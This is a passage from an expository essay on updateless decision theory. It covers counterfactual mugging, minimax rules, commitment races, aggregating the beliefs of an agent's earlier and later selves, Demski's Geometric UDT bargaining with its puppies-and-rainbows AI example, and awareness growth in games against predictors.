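In the mugging, the agent has perfect information about the coin, but no policy is best in both worlds, because refusing to pay saves $100 in one and forfeits $1,000 in the other.

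### Rules that seem to need no prior

Statisticians have long faced a version of this problem. An estimation method that ignores the data and always answers "5" can't be beaten when the true value is 5, so no sensible method can be best for every possible true value. One response is to use rules that don't use a prior. The minimax rule picks the policy whose worst case is least bad. The minimax-regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the world in question.

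In the mugging, minimax recommends refusing, since the worst outcome is $0 for an agent that refuses and −$100 for one that pays. Minimax regret instead recommends paying with probability 10/11. An agent that pays with probability q has a regret of $100q on heads and $1,000(1 − q) on tails, and the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at about $91 each.

These rules have not quite escaped the need for a prior, as Lim and Park (2026) explain in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. A minimax problem can be treated as a game in which Nature picks the prior that is worst for the decision-maker. If this game has an equilibrium, the minimax rule is also the best rule under that prior, known as the least favourable prior. This prior depends on the choice itself, including the criterion and the options on offer, whereas an ordinary Bayesian's prior describes what that person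 believes and stays the same whatever choice comes up.

In the mugging, the minimax-regret agent acts as if heads had probability 10/11. If the predictor cuts the reward from $1,000 to $60, the same agent pays with probability 3/8, as if heads had probability 3/8, even though the coin hasn't changed. An agent that believes the coin is fair would value the minimax-regret policy for the original game at about $409, less than the $450 it would expect from always paying.

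These rules don't reconcile the earlier and later selves either. Lim and Park prove that a minimax rule remains optimal after the data arrive if the decision-maker updates the least favourable prior, but they point out that the updated prior need not match what the decision-maker then believes. They give examples in which a reasonable researcher would want to abandon the rule after seeing the data. Their proof also assumes that payoffs depend only on the act chosen after the data that actually arrive, so it doesn't extend to the mugging. In the mugging, a later self that has seen heads wants to pay with probability 0, no matter which rule recommended paying with probability 10/11.

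### Can information harm an updateless agent?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who helped develop a related theory called functional decision theory, objected to Soto's account in a comment on the post, saying he did not recognise updatelessness as a refusal to learn. In his view, learning is responding to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted. An agent that does this never needs to stay ignorant, unless another agent perversely punishes it for knowing things.

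Given a fixed prior, Yudkowsky is right. In the mugging, Good's theorem about free information fails for an updateful agent only because its later self won't carry out the best policy. The theorem holds for an updateless agent because its later self will carry out that policy.

Soto accepted that an updateless agent can decide in advance to let its later acts depend on what it learns. The difficulty is deciding when to do so, because every rule for this depends on the agent's beliefs, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Information is guaranteed to do no harm only in expected value under the prior. Suppose an agent starts out certain that the predictor's coin is fair, when it actually lands heads 95% of the time. The agent pays, expecting to gain $450 a game, but loses $45 a game on average. It never revises its view of the coin, however many games it plays.

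Soto's main worry is about interactions between agents, which the post illustrates with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. A driver gets +1 if only the other swerves, −1 if it alone swerves, 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does and then picks the best response is easy to exploit, because an opponent who knows this will commit to going straight. The driver will then swerve and get −1.

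The driver could instead commit to going straight before it learns anything about its opponent. If it thinks the opponent will give way with probability g, this is worth

g − 10(1 − g) = 11g − 10,

which is better than −1 when g is above 9/11. But if both drivers start with g = 0.9, both commit, and they crash. Each has followed the best policy under its prior, and neither has mishandled any information in Yudkowsky's sense. Soto calls the general pattern a commitment race, in which agents hurry to commit before they learn something that would weaken their position.

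Another commenter proposed designing software that no information could harm. If the software ever calculated that a piece of information had negative value, it could use the details of the calculation to identify a possible situation in which it would misuse that information. It could then bind its future self to act differently in that situation. At worst, it could always do what it would have done without the information.

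This would work in the mugging if the system knew of the game before the toss. If it first heard of the game after the coin had landed, it would have to ask what its ignorant self would have wanted. But that is the updateless procedure again, and the answer depends on the ignorant self's prior. Soto replied that designers might manage this for a particular prior, such as the one people actually have, but that no design could do it for all priors. The commenter then asked whether all priors might at least converge on good behaviour after enough observations. They don't, because an agent whose prior says that the future will be unlike the past moves further from the truth as it gathers evidence.

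The commenter also suggested that in Chicken, a driver whose opponent has committed to going straight should sometimes go straight too, often enough that the opponent would have done better to cooperate. With the payoffs above, suppose that cooperating drivers toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 0 to each on average. If the driver goes straight with probability r against a bully, the bully gets 1 − 11r on average, so bullying is worse than cooperating when r is above 1/11. But at that threshold, a driver facing a bully who goes ahead anyway gets about −1.82 on average, compared with −1 for swerving. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if at least about 45% of would-be bullies cooperate because of it. Soto replied similarly that the other player might have its own idea of fairness and punish anyone whose idea is too different, so whether to adopt the policy again depends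 on the agent's prior.

### Is it only a matter of order?

Nesov, who devised the mugging, raised a different objection in a reply to Soto's separate note. He denied that there is a trade-off between updating and not updating, and argued that what matters is the order in which the agent does things. The agent may know a fact, provided it doesn't use that fact while choosing how to respond to it. Once it has chosen a policy, it can apply the policy to the fact immediately.

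Nesov's example is Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent can work out what a weaker predictor has predicted. If the agent uses the prediction while choosing its policy, its reasoning becomes too complicated for the predictor to follow. So it should first decide how to respond to each possible prediction, using reasoning the predictor can follow, and only then use the prediction. This in effect turns the problem into Newcomb's problem with a transparent box. On this account, an agent delays using a fact so that others who want to coordinate with it can understand what it will do.

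This corrects the idea that commitment requires ignorance, but the agent still has to decide which facts belong in the first stage. In the mugging, it uses the coin's odds at that stage and leaves out the result. If it left out the odds too, it would have no basis for preferring to pay, and if it included the result, it would refuse. Staging the computation gives the agent a way to act on a prior but no way to choose one.

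Soto gave a similar answer to someone who suggested adding more stages, each choosing how the next should use its information. More stages offer more protection against using a fact too early, but they also give more control to an early stage that knows very little. The learning schemes that people have since proposed address how quickly that early stage should itself be allowed to learn.

### What the proof leaves open

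The proof shows that no rule can be best for every prior without taking the prior as an input. UDT does take a prior as an input, so the proof doesn't rule it out. Demski, who defends UDT, described the drawback of this in a 2026 essay. He treats a decision problem as an environment in which any decision procedure can be tested for its average performance, and he requires the agent's probabilities to match the environment's. UDT defines an optimal procedure for each problem of this kind, but not a single procedure that is optimal for all of them, because the problem doesn't include a prior and the procedure has to supply one.

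Suppose an agent faces two muggings, one with a fair coin and one with a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, and isn't told the odds in either. In both cases it sees heads and hears the request, so it must do the same thing in both. If it pays, it gains $450 on average in the first and loses $45 on average in the second, while refusing gets it nothing in either. It could do the best thing in both only if it started each with the right prior. This difficulty is easy to miss in the usual description of the mugging, because the predictor announces the odds.

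Demski considers this a real drawback of UDT. He says causal and evidential decision theory are optimal for fewer problems but need only the agent's current beliefs (and, for causal decision theory, some causal information). The drawback is small if the agent's design already includes a prior, but someone still has to specify what that prior contains, including which mathematical truths. A predictor can announce the odds of a coin, but it is much less clear what odds an agent that has calculated a digit of pi should assign to that digit having been different. Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, which is a demanding requirement for any prior.

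A second response to the proof is to restrict the class of problems. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a forum post that grew out of a discussion with Demski, identifies a class in which an agent should learn before choosing its policy. Its example is a mugging with smaller stakes. If a bit comes up 0, the predictor asks for $1. If it comes up 1, the predictor pays $2, provided the agent would have paid on 0. An auxiliary bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, matches the first bit 75% of the time. Should the agent look at the auxiliary bit before choosing its policy?

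If the agent doesn't look, its best policy is to pay whenever asked, which is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it looks and sees a 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it looks and sees a 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so it should refuse. Each case comes up half the time, so looking first is worth $0.625 on average, 12.5¢ more than not looking.

This works only if the predictor uses the actual auxiliary bit when it considers what the agent would have done. Suppose the predictor instead always imagines the agent seeing an auxiliary bit of 0. Then an agent that looks first and refuses to pay when it sees a 0 never receives the $2. It would have done better by deciding before it looked that it would pay.

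The post generalises the example by dividing the facts into those that the predictor holds fixed when it considers alternatives and those that it varies. For each way the fixed facts might turn out, the agent can choose the best policy for responding to the rest. This is at least as good as using one policy throughout, so information about the fixed facts never has negative value. In this class of problems, an agent can get the benefits of both learning and commitment by updating on everything the predictor holds fixed and remaining updateless about everything else.

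To use this recipe, the agent has to know which kind of fact it is dealing with. That may be easy for a coin, but it is harder for mathematical facts, because a predictor that imagines a different digit of pi would also have to change every other calculation that bears on the digit, and there may be no clear point at which to stop. Soto mentions a similar restriction in unpublished work by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, where updateless policies do well in the long run as long as the environment doesn't contain too much information that is harmful to learn.

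The remaining option is to look for a policy that does acceptably under several priors, rather than one that is best under every prior. For instance, an agent could maximise expected utility under a weighted mixture of its earlier and later selves' probabilities. It would then need a reason for choosing those weights.

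## Can the two selves settle on a compromise?

Suppose we treat the two selves as separate parties and look for a policy that both could live with. The simplest way to build one is to average. Give the earlier self a weight w between 0 and 1, give the later self the remaining 1 − w, and choose the policy that maximises

w × (its value to the earlier self) + (1 − w) × (its value to the later self).

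In the mugging, the two selves have the same utilities, so this sum is the expected value under a weighted average of their probabilities, w × P_earlier + (1 − w) × P_later.

### Averaging the selves' beliefs

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum like the one above, for some choice of weights. In their geometric proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its values to the two parties. Because the agent can randomise between policies, the points fill a convex shape. At any point on the upper-right edge of this shape, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives the weights. So if the selves share utilities, any Pareto-optimal compromise amounts to averaging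 their beliefs.

In the mugging, the earlier self gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the later self gives it 1. The blend gives heads 1 − w/2, and paying is worth

w × $450 − (1 − w) × $100 = $550w − $100.

| Earlier self's weight | Blended probability of heads | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −$100 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | −$45 |
| 2/11 | 10/11 | $0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | +$175 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +$450 |

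Under the compromise, the agent pays if the earlier self's weight is above 2/11, or about 18%. Pareto-optimality doesn't help to choose the weight, because any change in the probability of paying helps one self and hurts the other, which makes every probability Pareto-optimal.

The earlier self, judging by its own probabilities, would set the weight w at 1, and the later self would set it at 0. Even the seemingly impartial rule of giving every self equal weight depends on how we count selves. Suppose each minute the agent spends thinking after it sees the coin counts as a later self. If the agent thinks for five minutes, the earlier self has one-sixth of the weight and the agent refuses to pay. If it thinks for only four, the earlier self has one-fifth and the agent pays.

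We might also ask why only one later self gets a share, since if the coin had landed tails, the later self would have been certain of tails. If we average the heads self and the tails self, weighting each by its probability before the toss, we get 0.5 for heads, which is the earlier self's view. The self that has seen heads will object that the tails self doesn't exist and should have no share, which brings back the original disagreement.

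The agent must also follow the blend updatelessly. If it conditions the blended probabilities on heads, the probability of tails drops to zero and the agent refuses, whatever the weights were. Averaging therefore produces another updateless agent with a different prior, and no policy is best for every prior.

### When tastes differ too

Real people's tastes change along with their beliefs, which makes averaging much harder. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, then maximises expected utility. They required the group to adopt any belief its members all share and to make Pareto-optimal choices. They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs, in which the group takes its probabilities from a single member, can meet these conditions.

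In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1993, final version 1995) found a similar problem within Leonard Savage's axioms, the standard foundation for expected utility with subjective probabilities. If the group members' beliefs or tastes are varied enough, fairly weak Pareto conditions lead to some form of dictatorship. Under a stronger condition, which requires the group to prefer an option whenever some member prefers it and nobody objects, no rule works unless the members have identical beliefs or identical utilities.

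A little algebra for two people shows where the trouble comes from. Write E₁[U₂] for the expected value of the second person's utility by the first person's probabilities, and so on. To respect the Pareto principle, the group should value a policy at some weighted sum of E₁[U₁] and E₂[U₂], since these are the quantities the two people care about. But suppose the group averages beliefs with weights α and 1 − α, and averages utilities with weights β and 1 − β. It then values the policy at

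αβ E₁[U₁] + α(1 − β) E₁[U₂] + (1 − α)β E₂[U₁] + (1 − α)(1 − β) E₂[U₂].

The two middle terms combine one person's beliefs with the other's tastes, and neither person judges policies that way. Both terms vanish only if α and β are both 1 or both 0, which makes one person a dictator. But if the two people have the same tastes, U₁ and U₂ are the same function and the terms merge into a plain average of beliefs. This is why the theorems don't apply to the selves in the mugging.

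*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates the doubt about whether to keep the Pareto principle when beliefs differ with a story about two gentlemen who must decide whether to duel. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, and each values winning at 1 and not duelling at 0. The first values losing at −5 and the second at 0. Both want the duel, which they value at 0.1 and 0.85 respectively. But if we average their beliefs and their tastes, each has an even chance of winning and the duel is worth −0.75. They agree only because each expects to win, and at most one of them can be right.

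Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler responded by applying the Pareto principle only where the parties' beliefs aren't in dispute. A group can then average both beliefs and utilities without a dictator. Dietrich points out that such a group still handles new information badly. Suppose the gentlemen learn that the second doesn't have the superior weapon he might have had. If each updates and the group then averages their new beliefs, the duel is worth −0.19. If the group updates its earlier average, the duel is worth about +0.08. So the decision to fight would depend on whether the group averages beliefs before or after updating.

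Dietrich proves that, under modest conditions, a group can avoid this only by averaging beliefs geometrically. This means multiplying the members' probabilities together, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the mugging, this rule gives tails a probability proportional to 0.5^w × 0^(1 − w), where w is the earlier self's weight. That is zero unless w is exactly 1. So a compromise that handles learning in the orthodox way leaves the earlier self with no influence once the coin has landed, however small the later self's weight.

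More recent work examines the limits of these theorems. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to a wider class of preferences than expected utility. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) finds that an approximate compromise without a dictator is possible if the parties' tastes are close enough. One person's selves a week apart may well have tastes that close. But they would then be in the same situation as in the mugging, where a compromise exists for every weight and nothing determines which weight to use.

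### Rewarding the better predictor

Perhaps each party's weight could depend on how well its beliefs predict what happens. Critch and Russell's main result concerns parties who begin with different priors and share an agent that will act for them after making some observations. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

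Splitting the cake is worth 20 to each. But Alice and Bob can in effect bet on the cake's color: if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that gives their interests fixed weights can't carry out this policy, and Critch and Russell show that anything it does instead is worse for at least one of them.

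The robot has to change the weights as it learns. It multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then has a weighted value of 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it has a weighted value of 20.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book about how to decide when one's values change over time, defends the same formula for averaging people's beliefs. The formula can penalize a single miss harshly. Julia Staffel objected with the case of two pollsters, Ann and Nate, who have been equally accurate throughout their careers. Ann gives some event a probability of 0.8 and Nate gives it 0.2. The event happens, and Nate's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Pettigrew replies that ordinary learning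 has the same feature. If someone knows that a coin is biased 80% one way or the other, and has seen 500 heads and 500 tails, one more head will raise their probability that it favors heads from 0.5 to 0.8.

If the coin in the mugging lands heads, the formula would cut the earlier self's share from a half to a third, because the earlier self gave heads only a 50% chance. But the later self gave heads 100% after looking at the coin, so it didn't predict the result, whereas Critch and Russell's parties fix their priors and agree on a policy before the observations arrive.

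Their theorem also doesn't fit the mugging for a more technical reason. It assumes that the agent can find the best act after one series of observations without considering what it would do after another. This fails in the mugging, where the payoff after tails depends on what the agent would do after heads. The theorem also has each party judge an act by its expected value given what the agent has already observed. Given heads, both selves value paying at −$100, so the formula recommends refusing whatever the weights are. The result about weighted sums of whole policies doesn't need the assumption, so the 2/11 threshold stands.

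Even where the theorem applies, there is the familiar problem that a party who loses the bet may want to back out. Once the cake turns out to be green, Alice gets nothing and would much rather split it. Critch and Russell note that contracts of this kind are attractive provided the parties remain willing to uphold them after the implicit bets have been settled. In the mugging, the later self is asked to uphold such a contract.

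### Can an agent defer to both selves?

Pettigrew treats a person as something like a company whose successive selves take turns as chief executive. In one of the book's examples, Blandine wanted to be a musician for years but has recently come to prefer particle physics. She receives an invitation to join a band and an offer to study physics on the same day. Pettigrew argues that she may give some weight to what she used to want, and that the self in charge should use a weighted average of the utilities of the person's past, present and future selves.

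Pettigrew thinks the current self should use its own credences rather than average all the selves' credences in the same way. Its credences already take account of whatever it knows about its other selves' past and future beliefs. All the selves want their beliefs to be accurate, so none has grounds for complaint if the current self uses its best estimate of the truth, though they would if it imposed its own tastes on them. In the mugging, the selves differ only in their beliefs, not their tastes, so this method lets the later self decide, and it refuses to pay.

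Pettigrew concludes that rationality does very little to fix the weights on utilities. The considerations the book offers are closer to moral ones. A person might give more weight to selves who share their values or memories, and might owe something to an earlier self whose sacrifices now benefit them. That last consideration is little help to the earlier self in the mugging, because on heads the later self has received no benefit.

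Could the agent instead treat both selves as authorities on the coin? Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, shows that deferring to two authorities is harder than it sounds. Suppose you consult two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, and would like to meet four conditions:

- If you learn only Al's forecast, you adopt it.
- If you learn only Bert's forecast, you adopt it.
- If you learn both forecasts, you adopt a weighted average of them, with fixed positive weights.
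- You think there is some chance that they will disagree.

No set of probabilities meets all four. If Al forecasts a 60% chance of rain and you adopt his figure, then 60% must also equal the weighted average of 60% and the forecast you now expect from Bert. So you must expect Bert to forecast 60% as well. In general, once you learn either forecast, your expectation of the other must equal it. If A and B are the two forecasts, the averages of A², B² and AB are therefore all equal, so the average of (A − B)² is zero and you must be certain that the two forecasts agree.

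Gallow suggests that you can stop deferring fully to either forecaster taken alone, or let one trump the other. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, extend the impossibility to a larger class of averaging methods. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, constructs an exception in which the forecasts can take infinitely many values and the weights vary with them. It works because you know that one expert has all of the other's information and more, but you don't know which one.

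In the mugging, the earlier self already defers to the later one about how the coin landed, so neither self thinks the probability of heads is the blended figure of 75%. That figure only represents how much the agent should care about the outcome on tails, and no further evidence about the coin could show whether w should be 0.1 or 0.5.

### From averaging to bargaining

Bargaining theory is meant to derive the weights instead of taking them as given. John Nash's 1950 solution starts from a fallback, the outcome if the parties reach no agreement. Each party's gain from a proposal is its utility under the proposal minus its utility under the fallback. The parties choose the proposal with the largest product of gains, among those that leave nobody worse off than the fallback. The choice of units doesn't matter, because doubling all of one party's utilities doubles every product, so the same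 proposal still has the largest.

The earlier and later selves can't reach a compromise by bargaining in the mugging, because whichever self controls the fallback gets everything it wants. The later self holds the money, so a natural fallback is refusing to pay. Any chance of paying would leave the later self worse off, so it would reject every proposal. If the fallback were paying, the earlier self would reject every change.

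Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) sets up the bargain differently. Demski offers it as a concrete version of open-minded updatelessness, an idea about agents whose priors have left something out. The procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses, and treat each hypothesis as a party that judges policies by their expected value if it is true.
2. Take as the fallback the policy that an updateful agent would follow.
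3. Choose the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback.

The later self's perspective enters the bargain through the fallback. An updateful agent learns in the ordinary way, favouring a hypothesis more as the evidence for it grows. The fallback for each hypothesis is how well such an agent would do on average if that hypothesis were true. The bargain may improve on this result but can't make it worse. So if the agent later learns that a hypothesis is true, it can't complain that it would have done better on average, given that hypothesis, by being updateful.

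### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's example is a powerful machine that doesn't yet know whether people value rainbows or puppies. The odds are even, and the machine will find out within seconds of being switched on. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. If they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make.

| Policy | If rainbows are right | If puppies are right | Expected value |
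|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make the wrong thing in each world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the right thing in each world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless machine learns what people want and makes it, just as an updateful one would. Nothing in one world depends on what the machine would do in the other, so the two selves agree, as they ordinarily do.

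In the second version, each hypothesis concerns both worlds. If rainbows are right, then rainbows are also good in the world where people value puppies, and likewise for puppies. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a name from the researcher Diffractor. Value in one world could depend on the other even if the other isn't real, because a world may contain a detailed simulation of the other one, or people in it may care about what would have happened. A predictor could also reward or punish one world for what the machine would do in the other, as in the mugging.

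| Policy | If rainbows are right | If puppies are right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Make the wrong thing in each world | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make the right thing in each world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Ordinary UDT now always makes rainbows. Even if the machine learns that people value puppies, it makes rainbows, because that was the best plan before it learned this.

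The fallback is an updateful machine, which makes the right thing in each world. This is worth 100 if rainbows are right and 90 if puppies are. Making more rainbows would lower the value under the puppy hypothesis below 90, and making more puppies would lower the value under the rainbow hypothesis below 100. Any trade would leave one side worse off, so the result stays at 100 and 90. Under the original prior this is worth 95, which is 5 less than always making rainbows. Making the wrong thing in each world gives the same values, so the product of gains doesn't distinguish the two policies, and bargaining would need an added rule that the fallback wins ties.

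A commenter pointed out that Demski's formula can pick the wrong policy without the rule that no hypothesis may have a negative gain. If the machine makes nothing, the gains are −100 and −90, and their product is +9,000, which is higher than the product for any policy in the table. The rule is easy to add, and Demski's description of the bargain assumes it.

Bargaining helps more when the fallback is wasteful. Suppose the rainbow world can produce twice as many puppies as the puppy world, and the puppy world can produce twice as many rainbows as the rainbow world. Making rainbows in the rainbow world and puppies in the puppy world still gives the two hypotheses 100 and 90. Swapping the products gives them 200 and 180, so both gain and the bargain selects the swap.

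### The mugging as a bargain

In the mugging, the natural hypotheses are heads and tails. An updateful agent refuses to pay, so the fallback is $0 on both. Paying with any positive probability lowers the expected payoff on heads below $0, so Geometric UDT refuses, whereas ordinary UDT would pay.

The same toss could also settle a second mugging with the roles reversed. The predictor asks for $100 on tails, and on heads it pays $1,000 if the agent would have paid on tails.

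| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |
| Pay in both | −$100 + $1,000 = +$900 | +$1,000 − $100 = +$900 |

The agent gains $900 under each hypothesis, so the bargain is to accept the deal. The self that sees heads pays $100 and receives $1,000, so it has no reason to regret the deal as a whole. But it would be $100 richer if it could keep the reward and refuse to pay, so the agent has to stick to the policy.

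When the gains are uneven, the bargain can involve a probability of paying between 0 and 1. Suppose the reversed mugging pays only $150 on heads. If the agent pays both times, it gets $50 on heads and $900 on tails, for a product of 45,000. If it always pays on tails but pays on heads only 80% of the time, it averages $70 on heads and $700 on tails, for a product of 49,000, the highest possible.

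This policy is worth $385 under the prior, which gives heads a probability of 1/2, compared with $475 for paying both times. Demski would say that the agent is following a "fair" prior instead of its "honest" one. Any Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected value under some weighting of the hypotheses, and the weighting for this bargain gives heads a probability of 10/11. Averaging couldn't supply this kind of number, but the agent had to choose a fallback and a list of hypotheses to get it.

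### The partition decides the result

How the agent divides its prior into hypotheses can change its decision, even when the prior, the utilities and the game stay the same. Suppose it has only one hypothesis, "the coin is fair". In the single mugging, that hypothesis gains $450 from paying and no other hypothesis loses, so the agent pays. With only one hypothesis, maximising the gain is the same as maximising expected value under the prior, so Geometric UDT is the same as ordinary UDT. If the agent instead divides its prior into heads and tails, it refuses.

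Choosing the partition is therefore close to choosing between the selves. If each hypothesis matches something a later self might learn, every such self has a veto. If the hypotheses are coarser than that, the earlier self can trade losses in one possible outcome against gains in another, as it wanted to.

Other partitions give different answers. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the coin is fair or lands heads 90% of the time. Paying has an expected value of $450 if the coin is fair and $10 if it is biased, so the agent pays. If the biased coin would instead land heads 95% of the time, paying would lose $45 on average under that hypothesis, and the agent refuses, even if it thinks the chance of such a coin is one in a million.

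This is hard to accept when the game is repeated. Over a hundred muggings, each with a fresh toss of a fair coin, the policy of always paying gains $45,000 on average and has less than a two in a quintillion chance of ending in a loss. But if every sequence of tosses counts as a hypothesis, one hypothesis is a hundred heads, in which case the agent loses $10,000. So the bargain rules out the policy. It also rules out every other policy that ever pays, because the coin might land heads from the first payment onwards.

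Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability, for instance by raising each gain to that power. This makes the result less sensitive to pointless subdivisions. In the example with uneven gains, splitting heads into "heads and it is raining" and "heads and it is dry" makes the heads side count twice without the weighting, and the probability of paying on heads drops from 80% to about 57%. With the weighting, it stays at 80%. But weighting doesn't remove the veto, because the compromise must still do at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis, even a very improbable one.

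Pettigrew's way of averaging utilities has a similar weakness, because the result depends on how finely the outcomes are described. In one of the book's examples, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child. If the only outcomes are adopting and not adopting, adopting is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. If the description also specifies whether the child is an introvert or an extrovert, and how the parent's feelings about this will change, adopting is worth 0. Pettigrew responds that there must be a privileged level of description for the averaging. A defender of Geometric UDT could say the same about hypotheses, but would then have to explain which level is privileged.

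### Is making only rainbows a mistake?

The main objection in the comments on Demski's post was that the second version of the puppy problem doesn't need fixing. If neither hypothesis makes value depend on which world the machine is in, there is no point in finding out, and the machine should make rainbows because they are cheaper.

Demski replied that the answer depends on what the even odds represent. If people's preferences really are a half-and-half mixture of puppies and rainbows, then always making rainbows is right. But the odds might instead express uncertainty about which of the two people truly value. In that case it would be best to satisfy their true values, and always making rainbows is a catastrophe if they truly value puppies. The commenter objected that even if the odds express uncertainty, someone whose true values may be nosy is just as happy to impose them on the other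 world, so the gamble on rainbows still looks best.

Demski then said the argument had a "somewhat frequentist flavor". Frequentist statisticians suppose that a quantity has a true value and look for methods with guarantees that hold whatever that value is. Similarly, Demski supposes that there are true values and looks for a policy that is good according to those values, even if another policy has a higher expected value under the agent's own probabilities.

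This is a coherent thing to want, but Demski overstates the case for the bargain in saying that one can know it is better by one's true values, whatever they are. The bargain is at least as good as the updateful fallback on every hypothesis, but if rainbows are right, it is worth only 100, while always making rainbows is worth 200. The bargain gives up a good outcome to protect against a bad one, and someone who accepts the prior as it stands has no reason to make that trade.

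Another commenter proposed changing the machine's goal so that it aims only to match the values it finds in its own world. Demski had already considered a similar fix, giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, and rejected it because human values may well be nosy.

Demski acknowledges that the method also breaks down when hypotheses are exactly opposed. Suppose we add one hypothesis on which kittens are good in every world and another on which they are equally bad. Any change in the number of kittens makes one of these hypotheses worse off than the fallback, so every acceptable policy leaves that number alone and gives both a gain of zero. The product of all the gains is then always zero, so the method ranks all acceptable policies equally, even if some would let the puppy and rainbow hypotheses gain a lot by trading with each other.

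If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no change can improve the outcome under one hypothesis without worsening it under another. Demski expects this to be common in machine learning, where the set of hypotheses is very broad. He suggests that the policy might only need to be Pareto-optimal for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the correct hypothesis about what people value. Someone would then have to decide which hypotheses to leave out, and whose probabilities to use in judging whether the correct one is still included.

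## What if the earlier self had overlooked a possibility?

Both selves in the mugging know that the coin could land either way. But an agent may commit to a policy and only later think of a possibility that its prior left out, which philosophers call awareness growth. The earlier self then had no opinion about the possibility that makes the later self want to change course.

### Why this is not updating

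Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (2022), describes someone who sorts people's politics into liberal, centrist and conservative. They give their friend Jan a 3/12 chance of being a liberal, 2/12 of being a centrist and 7/12 of being a conservative. If they learn that Jan isn't a conservative, conditionalization moves these to 3/5, 2/5 and 0. But suppose they learn nothing about Jan and instead acquire the concept of a leftist. How likely should they think it is that Jan is one, and how should their other three credences change?

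Conditionalization gives no answer here because it rescales the credences an agent already has, and this person had no credence about whether Jan was a leftist. A credence of 0 would be different, since it would mean that the person had considered the possibility and ruled it out.

Awareness growth and learning often happen together. A player who discovers a rule halfway through a board game conceives of the rule for the first time and also learns that it applies. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) separates this into two steps, in which the player first becomes aware of the rule and then conditionalizes on its being true. An updateless agent doesn't conditionalize when it evaluates policies, but it still has to decide what to do about its new awareness.

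### Chicken against a predictor

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) works through the problem with a game of Chicken. Alice plays against a predictor that foresees her policy perfectly. The predictor moves first and either dares (drives straight on) or swerves. Alice sees its move and then chooses between the same two options. If the predictor swerves and she dares, she gets 0, her best result. If it dares and she swerves, she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10.

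The predictor chooses its best response to whatever policy it foresees. If Alice would swerve when dared, it dares and she gets −1. If she would dare when dared, it swerves and she gets 0. Her best policy is therefore to always dare. Yet once the predictor has dared, swerving is better for her by 9 points. As in the mugging, her payoff in one branch depends on what she would do in another.

Suppose that some predictors are "crazy" and dare regardless of Alice's policy. They need not be irrational, since they might have unusual preferences. Let p be Alice's prior probability that she is facing a crazy predictor.

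- Always daring is worth (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p.
- Swerving when dared is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor then dare.

When dared, Alice should swerve if p is above 1/10 and dare if it is below. Daring is worth −0.5 at p = 5% and −5 at p = 50%.

Here p is the prior probability, before Alice sees what the predictor does. A normal predictor never dares an Alice whose policy is always to dare back. So if she has that policy and sees a dare, she can be certain that the predictor is crazy and that she will crash unless she swerves. If p was 5%, an updateless Alice still drives straight, for the same reason that she would pay the mugger.

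### Two ways to respond

Suppose next that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. As far as she can tell, always daring guarantees her 0. Then the predictor dares, which she thought couldn't happen. Macé and colleagues assume that this makes her think of crazy predictors, though they note that she might doubt her senses instead.

Alice could be "closed-minded" and keep to her original plan. This is dynamically consistent, but she would crash into every crazy predictor because she once failed to consider a possibility. Closed-mindedness can also leave an agent without instructions, if the old plan prescribes an act that a newly discovered rule makes impossible.

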